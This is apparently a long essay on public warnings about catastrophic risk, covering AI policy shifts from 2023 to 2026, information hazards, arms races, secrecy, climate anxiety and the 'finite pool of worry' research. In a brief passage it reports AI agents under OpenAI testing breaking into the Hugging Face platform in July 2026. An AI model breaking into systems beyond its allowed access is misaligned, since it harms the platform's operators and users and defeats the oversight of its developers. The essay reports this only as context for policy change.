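Public warnings about AI appeared to prompt government action in 2023. That spring, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In the autumn, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Britain held the first international AI safety summit.

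Policy then reversed without a matching change in public opinion. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and adopted a plan to speed up AI development. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60 per cent in various polls. The change of president explains the reversal much better than public opinion does.

American policy shifted again in June 2026, when an executive order set up a voluntary system for the government to examine top models before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open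 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Trump's own statements pointed in several directions that autumn:

- On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*.
- On 4 October he announced a task force on AI, according to the Washington Examiner (October 2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*.
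- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Reuters (November 2026) reported this in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.
- On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg (November 2026), in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

Britain went further, at least in words. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). The proposal binds nobody so far, and *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come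 before a British law.

The European Union delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The amendment that delayed them also banned apps that make fake nude images of people. That fits the idea that immediate harms are easier to legislate against, although a ban on one kind of app is also a much simpler law than the high-risk rules.

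Public concern alone can't explain why the government acted in 2026 and not in 2025, because most Americans were already worried in 2023. Something else must have changed, and a serious incident is one of several possibilities. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as METR (August 2026) describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. An incident like that can alarm voters and officials at the same time, so public concern and government action will seem connected even if officials never look at a poll.

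Leaders can also influence public opinion. When a prime minister warns that AI may escape human control, more people will probably tell pollsters they are worried. The employees who signed the July letter knew the technology from their own work and could be alarmed without seeing a poll. Company leaders have their own reasons to speak up, and critics say their warnings serve the companies. National security and competition with China also give governments reasons to act or to hold back.

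To separate these causes, researchers would need to know what officials read, whom they feared and what they would otherwise have done. Historians of the freeze have some of this information. McFarlane described the White House campaign against the movement to Wittner in 1999, 17 years after that campaign began, and Shultz's 1993 memoir records Reagan's remark about eliminating nuclear weapons. Most of the evidence so far about the decisions of 2026 is what politicians have chosen to say in public.

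## When spreading knowledge of a risk does harm

Warnings about a catastrophe can interest people who would like to cause one, push governments into a race for a dangerous technology, or leave the public distressed but no safer. The evidence for these harms is uneven. An al-Qaeda leader wrote that Western warnings had drawn his group's attention to biological weapons, but the group already wanted weapons of mass destruction and its programme failed. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped bring about the American one, though scientists spread that fear mostly in secret. Keeping quiet has also done a lot of damage, so it is usually more useful to ask who should learn what, and when.

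### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. It lists more than 30 kinds, some as minor as giving away the result of a football match. Only a few matter much for public warnings.

An idea hazard exists when a general idea is dangerous even without the details, because a capable person can work those out. Showing that something is possible may be enough to make others try it. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and if officials keep talking about one, he can guess where to look. An enemy hazard arises when information makes an opponent stronger, as a list of a country's weakest defences would.

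All three hazards require somebody who might cause the catastrophe on purpose, so they matter for engineered pandemics and other weapons but hardly at all for natural disasters. Bostrom's "psychological reaction hazard", the risk that news will make people miserable, applies to any danger.

Revealing weak points can help attackers, but it also helps people who want those weaknesses fixed. Suppose an exercise shows that a country's hospitals would run out of protective equipment within two weeks of a pandemic. If the health ministry publishes this finding, voters can demand more equipment. British voters couldn't do this while their government was withholding its report on Exercise Cygnus. A terrorist could also learn from the ministry's finding, but the ministry could reduce that risk by publishing the size of the shortage without saying where the remaining equipment is.

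Bostrom listed ways that information could do harm, but he deliberately didn't estimate how common or serious these harms are, or whether the benefits of information outweigh them. Estimating how often they occur requires evidence from actual cases.

### The al-Qaeda memo

In a message dated 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, told Muhammad Atif, the group's military chief, about his reading on biological weapons. Despite the weapons' extreme danger, he wrote, his side had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its constant worried talk of how easy they were to make. The message was among the files on two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller said the computers had come from Atif's office.

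The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the people in Washington.

This is about as direct as evidence of an attention hazard gets, since a leader of a terrorist group told a colleague in private where the idea came from. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) says American concern prompted al-Qaeda to start its programme, which is probably too strong. George Tenet, a former CIA director, thought the group became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda had also set up a committee on such weapons in the early 1990s, and *Al-Qaeda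 and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) describes an attempt to buy uranium in Sudan during that decade. The warnings may have drawn the group's attention to one kind of weapon, but it already wanted to kill large numbers of people.

The programme then went badly. It began with a budget of a few thousand dollars, and Zawahiri, unhappy with the results, dismissed its first scientist. The invasion forced the group to abandon its laboratory. Harmouch thinks that the programme was more advanced than people remember and that military and intelligence pressure stopped it. But the CTC Sentinel (2026) points out that Aum Shinrikyo failed to build true weapons of mass destruction even with money and trained scientists.

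Cohen had greatly exaggerated the danger, so his remark doesn't really fit Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information. The claim that biological weapons were easy to make seems to have attracted Zawahiri, and it was the least accurate part of the warnings. A more truthful and less tempting message to the public would have been that officials were preparing for such an attack but that it would be very hard to carry out.

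Even a treaty that bans a weapon can draw attention to it. Lewis and colleagues write that when Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own. The ban may also have deterred other states, which are harder to count, so this one bad result doesn't show that the treaty was a mistake.

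### How a warning can speed up a race

Learning how terrible a weapon would be in an enemy's hands may make people want it for themselves. The early history of the atomic bomb is the usual example.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because he saw how an army might use it. After German chemists published the discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939, at least three other physicists had the same idea within about a week. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish, but a team in Paris published in March and April. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a project immediately after. That month two German scientists had written to the army that the first country to use a nuclear explosive would have an "unsurpassable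 advantage", in a letter quoted on the history site Weapons and Warfare.

In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Britain, warned the government that Germany might be building an atomic bomb and that no shelter would protect people from it. They argued that the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar bomb, so Britain should start production as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack with one. They also asked the government to keep the memorandum secret, because any rumour might set German scientists thinking along the same lines.

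The historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on a bomb without credible reports of a German project. Yet German leaders decided against a crash programme in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). The United States gave its own project top priority that September, about three months after the German decision.

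So fear of a rival can speed up a race, even when the rival has stopped competing. It is much less clear that public warnings can. Szilard, Frisch and Peierls wrote to governments, not newspapers, and their warnings weren't enough on their own. President Roosevelt received a letter from Albert Einstein about the danger in October 1939, but Ord notes that the American project spent only $15 million over its first three years, compared with $1.8 billion over the next three. Spending rose in large part because British scientists had shown a bomb was feasible. The Soviet Union likewise expanded its programme right after Hiroshima, when the Americans had proved beyond doubt that a bomb would work.

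Better intelligence about Germany might even have slowed the Americans down. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article suggests that it would have weakened the case for hurrying, though the article accepts that the physicists were right to act on what they knew in 1942.

Some people make a similar complaint about warnings that AI could cause human extinction. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most insistent people to warn about AI, had done more than anyone to speed up human-level AI, partly by getting others interested in it. Salon (2024) published a criticism of the investor Jaan Tallinn, who says the AI race could kill everyone but also led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in 2021. Investors like Tallinn can reply, much as Frisch and Peierls argued, that someone was going to build the technology and that they wanted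 careful people among the builders.

But the analogy is imperfect, because having a bomb may deter an enemy who has one, while building an AI system first is no protection if nobody can control it. A warning about loss of control should therefore discourage racing, as long as people believe all of it. If they believe that AI will be enormously powerful but doubt that control could be lost, the warning may encourage racing instead.

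People inside the companies now seem to take both parts seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI paused some of its advanced model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The early warnings may now be helping to slow companies down. It's hard to say how much they sped up development in the first place, because companies have strong commercial reasons to build AI anyway.

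### Emergency powers and rash decisions

People who believe a threat is large enough may accept almost anything they are told will stop it. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no fixed end date. It also made spreading falsehoods that hindered the response punishable by up to five years in prison. Parliament ended the decree powers in June, but other emergency measures followed. When the last Covid emergency ended in 2022, the government declared a new one because of the war in Ukraine. Governments did need to act fast in 2020, and many gave their powers back, so the lesson is to set an end date for emergency powers rather than to hide the danger. That is harder with extinction risks, because the emergency may never clearly be over.

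Fear can also lead to the wrong countermeasure. In the late 1950s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The United States rushed to build more missiles. In 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had four such missiles, while the United States had about 40. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that the rush hastened the present situation, in which a president might have only minutes to respond to warning of an attack.

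Secrecy did much to sustain the false belief in a missile gap, because voters heard the frightening claim without the evidence against it. The US Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but other officials sidelined their views. President Dwight Eisenhower also doubted it, partly because of photographs from spy planes, but he didn't want to reveal the flights. The true numbers stayed secret for years after 1961.

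Secrecy can also harm people directly. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government waited almost three days to announce it, and many families went on giving their children contaminated milk. Doctors later diagnosed thousands of thyroid cancers among people exposed as children. A prompt warning to stop drinking local milk would have prevented many of these cancers.

### Distress and fatalism

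In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Brazil, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Britain and the United States, about climate change. Their main results were these:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| At least moderately worried | 84% |
| Very or extremely worried | 59% |
| Thought the future was frightening | 75% |
| Thought humanity was doomed | 56% |
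| Said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily life | 45% |

These numbers may overstate distress, because respondents came from an online panel and were answering questions about climate distress, which may have encouraged them to report it. Someone who agrees in a survey that "humanity is doomed" may still be planning for the future, for example by saving for a house. Hickman and colleagues also didn't test whether warnings had caused the distress. Worry tended to be greater in poorer countries that climate change is already hurting, so some of it probably comes from storms and heat rather than from the news. Many respondents also felt betrayed by governments, and those who did tended to be more distressed.

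People can also worry about a risk without becoming ill from it. Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues reported in 2022 that more than three-quarters of people in Britain were worried about climate change, but fewer than 5 per cent had anxiety that disrupted their sleep, concentration or work.

In a 2022 study of more than 12,000 people, many of them students, in 32 countries, Charles Ogunbode and colleagues found that people who were more anxious about climate change took more everyday environmental action in 24 countries and were more involved in activism in 12. They also had worse mental wellbeing in 31. If anxiety causes both the action and the worse wellbeing, it harms wellbeing almost everywhere but increases activism in only about a third of countries. The causes could also run the other way, since activists spend a lot of time reading bad news, and unhappy people may worry more about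 everything. The researchers couldn't tell which because they surveyed people only once.

Fatalism, the belief that nothing can be done, may make people less likely to act. In a 2019 study using surveys from several countries, Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith found that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were somewhat less likely to change their behaviour or to be willing to pay to fight it. Protection motivation theory predicts this, and it fits research showing that fear appeals work better when they tell people how to protect themselves. A warning may be worth the distress it causes if it also gives people something to do, but probably not if it convinces them they are doomed.

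That is awkward for anyone who believes the outlook is terrible. A doctor giving a bad prognosis tells the truth and also explains what treatment could still achieve. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent can likewise say truthfully that avoiding one depends partly on what people do.

### When the predicted disaster doesn't come

Some famous warnings have been wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed far fewer. In January 1991 Carl Sagan, who had popularised the idea of nuclear winter, warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells could disrupt farming in much of South Asia. Iraqi troops set hundreds of wells on fire, but little of the smoke rose high enough, and the harvests survived. Sagan later admitted the error. His failed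 prediction gave sceptics of nuclear winter an easy argument, even though the fires were a poor test of the theory because oil wells burn differently from cities.

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and reported in 2021 that the dates of 48 had already passed. They were most bothered by how many of the forecasters had admitted no uncertainty about the date. They worried that such failures make people distrust climate science, which is plausible, but they didn't measure trust. A survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries, published in 2025, found that trust in scientists was still moderately high.

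Tornado warnings and other short-term warnings are false often enough for researchers to compare places that have had many false alarms with places that have had few. Failed predictions of global catastrophe are too rare for this kind of comparison, so there is little direct evidence on how much each one reduces trust.

How much trust a forecaster should lose when a catastrophe doesn't happen depends on how likely she said it was. Suppose Ana gives a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in the next decade, Ben gives 1 per cent, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be the better forecaster. If the decade passes without a catastrophe, the reader's chance that Ana is the better forecaster should fall only from 50 per cent to 48 (0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99)). If Ana had said 90 per cent and Ben 10, it should fall to 10 per cent.

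Most people won't do this calculation, and many will remember only that Ana predicted a disaster. Stating the number still seems to help protect a forecaster's credibility. In experiments published in 2019, Sarah Jenkins and colleagues told people that an event was unlikely and then that it had happened. Forecasters lost less credibility if they had given the chance as a number than if they had only called the event "unlikely". The experiments didn't test predicted disasters that never come, but giving a number probably helps there too. Campaigners have a short-term reason not to give probabilities, because "we have ten years left" gets more attention than a range of probabilities.

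### Who should be told, and when

People who discover something dangerous can publish it, tell only experts and officials, or first tell those who can fix the problem and then tell everyone else later.

Publishing lets outsiders check whether the danger is real. In 2013 researchers described what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't stop. They withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse, which also limited who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually tested the toxin, they found that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Lewis and colleagues use the case to show that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. Bostrom also cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that secrecy mainly benefits insiders, because access to secrets gives them status and power. Kantrowitz believed that openness makes a country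 stronger, even militarily, at least in peacetime.

The best argument for telling only experts about a risk is that nobody can take information back once it is public. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* points out that a single well-meaning scientist can permanently release a dangerous technique, and urges writers not to cite or link to details of such techniques even when they are already public. This advice is sensible for technical details but works less well for whole subjects, because a government that keeps a danger secret can also hide its failure to prepare for it.

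Secrets are hard to keep, and late attempts to hide information can draw attention to it. In 2011 two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals in the laboratory. An American advisory board recommended against publishing the papers in full. This set off a worldwide argument, and journals published both papers the following year. During the Second World War, Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of leading physicists disappeared from the journals. After the war the US government removed one sensitive sentence from a later edition of its official report on the project. As Ord describes, the Soviets compared the two editions line by line and learned from the deletion which information was important.

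Staged disclosure is meant to combine the benefits of secrecy and publication. Computer security researchers commonly tell a software company about a flaw in private and publish it later, often after 90 days. This gives the company time to fix the flaw, and the deadline keeps it from ignoring the problem. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System, which directs internet traffic to the right addresses. He worked in secret with the major suppliers, who released their fixes together that July. Others worked out the flaw and published it within two weeks, earlier than he had planned, but by then many systems had been fixed.

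In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months so that it could watch for misuse. It found no strong evidence of misuse, and some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. A staged release can make people trust a company less, just as a failed prediction can, even if waiting was reasonable given what the company knew.

Delaying disclosure is most useful when someone can use the time to fix the problem. A software company can repair a flaw in weeks, but a vaccine takes months at best, and nobody has a proven way to control a highly advanced AI. A fixed 90-day deadline makes little sense for dangers like these. Officials would need longer, and the public would need another way to check that they were using the time well, such as an independent body that reports on progress without revealing the details.

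Most public warnings don't need the dangerous details. A voter who wants her government to prepare for an engineered pandemic has to know that experts consider it possible, what the hospitals lack and which minister is responsible, but not how to make the virus. Cases like Szilard's are harder because the idea alone is dangerous. Even his silence had limited effect, because other physicists thought of the chain reaction within about a week of fission becoming public.

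## Whether attention to one risk takes attention from others

People have limited time and perhaps limited worry, so a warning about one danger could lead them to neglect another. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people in several countries paid much less attention to climate change but stayed roughly as worried about it. In experiments, headlines about human extinction from AI didn't consistently make readers less concerned about the harm AI is already doing. Newspaper space, foundation money and legislative time are limited, and it is harder to tell whether such warnings divert them from other risks.

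### Worry and attention

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that worrying more about one threat makes people worry less about others. The finite pool of attention is the hypothesis that attending more to one threat leaves less attention for others. Suppose a nurse marched against climate change in 2019 and worked on a Covid ward in the spring of 2020. If only attention is finite, she stops reading about the climate but is as worried as ever when a friend brings it up. If worry is finite too, she also worries less about climate change, and the friend will find it harder to persuade her to march again.

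In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) traces the idea of finite worry to a 1991 article by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. They asked people whether they would prefer two bad events to happen on the same day or on different days. They explained the answers by supposing that people have limited emotional resources for coping with losses, and that these resources recover over time. This is quite different from the claim that fear of a pandemic reduces fear of climate change. If the resources recover within days, a new threat might displace old worries only briefly.

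Weber's more direct evidence comes from an experiment she and two colleagues ran with farmers in Argentina. The farmers faced the same planting decisions in two scenarios and rated their worry in each, from 0 to 10, about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices. The second scenario added a forecast of a bad season. The farmers then worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risk hadn't changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (correlations of −0.50 and −0.47).

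This is suggestive, but people who rate four worries together may use the scale to show which one matters most. A farmer who lowers politics from 8 to 6 may mean that the weather is now his bigger problem, not that he worries less about politics. Weber also doesn't mention a control group that rated its worries twice without seeing the forecast, so political worry might have fallen without it.

Weber's other example is that Americans seemed to care less about the environment and civil liberties after the attacks of September 2001, but she gives no figures. She and the psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh each later linked the 2008 recession to weaker concern about climate change. Weber advises people who communicate about risk to decide which set of risks they want the public to keep in mind, instead of promoting one at a time.

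She also describes how people can stop thinking about a danger even if there is no limit on how much they can worry. People who take one step against a danger often take no more, apparently because the first step calms them. In the same research, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate their fields or buy crop insurance. Perhaps a farmer with a full grain store simply needs insurance less. But if legislators also tend to stop after one step, passing one AI law might make them feel they had dealt with AI, whichever harm the law covered.

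### Competition for space on the agenda

News outlets have limited room for stories, however worried their audiences are. Zhu (1992) points out in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* that an American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes without commercials, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and that the front page of The New York Times usually had room for seven or eight. Audiences' attention is also limited. Even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average.

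Politicians run out of time in the same way. A committee can't hold two hearings at once, and staff drafting a bill on deepfakes have less time to draft one on testing advanced models. Zhu calls this competition zero-sum, meaning that one issue can rise on the agenda only if another falls. By 1992, cable channels had multiplied the hours of news, but he saw little evidence that the number of issues had grown too.

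Zhu expressed the idea as an equation. For two issues, such as the budget deficit and a war, it comes to:

change in concern about the deficit = b × (deficit news × people concerned about the war) − c × (war news × people concerned about the deficit)

The quantities in brackets are from the week before, and b and c measure how strongly news sways people. Suppose 30 per cent of people name the deficit as the country's most important problem, 20 per cent name the war, and b and c are both 0.01. In a week with 10 stories on the deficit and 20 on the war, the deficit gains 2 points (0.01 × 10 × 20) and loses 6 (0.01 × 20 × 30). It ends the week at 26 per cent and the war at 24. In this model, the more people name an issue, the more of them switch when the news turns to another.

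Zhu tested the model on the federal deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession between June 1990 and April 1991. He counted stories in The New York Times and on three networks, and compared the counts with polls about the country's most important problem. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August drew concern from the deficit to the conflict. A federal government shutdown in October drew it back to the deficit, and the military build-up then drew it to the conflict again.

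The recession was an exception. News about the deficit or the war made people more concerned about the recession, probably because reporters repeatedly explained how each might hurt the economy.

Zhu counts four of the six relationships he tested as competition, but two of those four weren't statistically significant. He had only 16 polls for 48 weeks, and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between them. The poll question also guaranteed some competition, because respondents could name only one problem as the most important. Someone who switched from naming the deficit to naming the war might have been as worried about the deficit as before.

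Later work mostly supports him. *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), from CCR, the Hong Kong research centre that Zhu directs, describes a study of 60 years of the American public agenda. In that study, issues competed more often than they rose together or moved independently.

Issues can compete even within a single story. In the four months after the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea in 2014, the more that news sites, blogs and Twitter users covered the ferry's owner, the less they covered the government, the other main target for blame. Related subjects don't always compete, though. Zhu cites a study in which coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases either rose together or moved independently.

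Attention to the risk of extinction from AI could either draw attention to AI's present harms or take it away from them. A reporter who covers a warning about extinction may mention biased hiring software in the same article, much as reporters on the Gulf conflict mentioned the recession. Or an editor may run an article about the warning instead of one about hiring software.

### The pandemic as a test

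Covid-19 suddenly gave almost everyone a large new worry, so researchers could check what happened to the old ones. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. If people have a limited capacity for worry, their concern about climate change should have been unusually low in the second survey.

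Concern about climate change had hardly changed. On three of four questions about how serious it was, answers did not change significantly. On the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans. When asked which was the bigger threat to the UK's future, 43 per cent said Covid-19 and 42 per cent said climate change. For the world as a whole, 33 per cent said Covid-19 and 55 per cent said climate change.

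Attention to climate change on Twitter did fall. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million tweets posted from within the UK. The share that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year to February 2020 to 0.064 per cent between March and August. The highest monthly share in the later period (0.085 per cent) was below the lowest in the earlier one (0.104 per cent). Only about 1.5 per cent of tweets mentioned "covid", so the fall can't be explained just by tweets about the virus adding to the total.

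The surveys could have missed a fall in concern if something else was pushing concern up. Youth climate strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires all took place between the two surveys. Evensen and colleagues doubt that these events explain the result, because hardly anyone had taken part in the protests, and hearing about any of the events wasn't associated with a change in how serious people thought climate change was. They suggest that climate change had become a permanent worry for many people, which it hadn't been in 2008. The surveys also measured how serious people thought the problem was, which isn't the same as how worried they felt.

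*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) combined about 20,000 survey responses from the United States, Italy and China with 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As Covid-19 cases rose, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but worried more about both. People who became more worried about the virus also tended to become more worried about the climate. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large American survey confirmed the main result that attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not.

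Worry may spread from one threat to another, so that a frightened person sees more danger in other things too. Some people also thought the pandemic and climate change were alike, but this explained only part of the link between worry about one and worry about the other. Lokshin and colleagues, who studied beliefs about past disasters, suspected that some people are more sensitive to threats in general. That would explain why some people worry about several things at once, but not why the same person's worries rose together as the pandemic grew.

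The economy was an exception to the fall in attention. When Covid-19 got more attention on Twitter and in the news, unemployment and economic problems did too. This matches Zhu's result for the recession thirty years earlier. It seems that a new threat can increase attention to a problem if people see the problem as a consequence of the threat.

Sharing of climate links on Facebook in the United States fell by 80 per cent as Covid-19 spread in spring 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn during record wildfires and then fell again. These findings come from *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022), which covers all links shared on Facebook in the country from August 2019 to December 2020.

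Evidence on whether war reduces worry about climate change is mixed. A conference paper, *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, compares surveys of about 27,000 people across the European Union in January 2022, just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the following autumn. Fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 countries, but Europe had an exceptionally hot summer between the surveys, which could have hidden any effect of the war. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites other work in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

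### Why the Twitter studies disagree

Two political scientists at Stony Brook University, Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, concluded that people have a limited capacity for worry. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) describes their analysis of nearly 19 million tweets. The number that mentioned climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, even though by 2021 Twitter had more users and the news carried more climate stories. When Covid-19 cases and deaths were higher, people posted fewer climate tweets, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger.

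Both hypotheses predict the fall in the number of tweets, so it can't show which is right. The fall in fear and anger is better evidence, and it also appears in a larger dataset. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) covers nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022 and uses three standard tools for detecting emotion in text. After accounting for hurricanes, wildfires, media coverage and the 2020 election, it finds that tweets about climate change contained less fear and anxiety when Covid-19 surged. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years.

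But the mood of the tweets can change even if people's feelings don't. Suppose 100 people tweet about the climate, 40 of them fearfully and 60 in a neutral tone. When the pandemic arrives, 30 of the fearful people and 20 of the neutral ones stop tweeting about the climate. Only 10 of the remaining 50 are fearful, so the fearful share has dropped from 40 to 20 per cent, although everyone is as afraid as before. This could easily happen if charities and researchers kept posting about the climate while anxious members of the public talked about the virus.

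Surveys have the opposite weakness. A question about climate change reminds people of a subject they may not have thought about for a month, and they report the worry they feel once reminded. So the two kinds of study may both be accurate. In 2020, people probably thought about climate change less often and felt less anxious about it from day to day, but were still worried when asked.

The surveys are better evidence than online posts of whether a new threat makes people stop caring about an old one, because they cover the same people over time or a broad sample, not just those who happen to post. The results suggest that campaigners who lose the public's attention during a crisis don't have to persuade everyone again afterwards. But the campaigners do have to get the subject back into the news, which may be hard.

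Researchers will struggle to repeat the Twitter work. Jiménez reports in Scientific American that academics could once apply for free access to the archive. After Twitter became X, downloading tweets on the scale of an earlier climate study would have cost at least $42,000 a month.

Polls that ask people to rank their concerns can make worry look finite when it isn't. *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips* (Collins, 2025) reports an Ipsos survey of 40,000 people in 50 countries. Fifty-two per cent put war among their top three concerns, and 31 per cent included climate change. In countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2025, the gap between climate change and the leading concern grew from 12 to 16 points. But respondents could choose only three concerns, so the concerns had to compete for places, as in Zhu's polls.

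### Headlines about extinction

Several prominent critics of the AI industry said in 2023 that talk of existential risk from AI reduces concern about present harms or action on them. The open letter and the statement on extinction had by then put the subject in the news. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, argued that putting hypothetical harms first moves resources and legislative attention away from existing ones.

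In three experiments, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the claim that concerns the public. They recruited 10,800 people online and balanced the samples for ideology and gender:

- **Study 1**, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans.
- **Study 2**, in May 2024, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- **Study 3**, in June 2024, had 4,800 Americans.

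Each participant was in one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

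Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, participants rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 used all three measures.

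The table shows how people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group. The right-hand column gives P values, adjusted for the number of tests. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without an adjustment they could expect three or four to look significant by chance.

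| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under .01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | .01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | .25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under .01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | .22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | .56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | .37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | .71 |
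| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | .051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | .67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they increased it. In every group of Study 3, people still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same, which is strange if they took existential risk to mean the end of humanity. These similar ratings fit the earlier evidence that people respond weakly to the size of a catastrophe.

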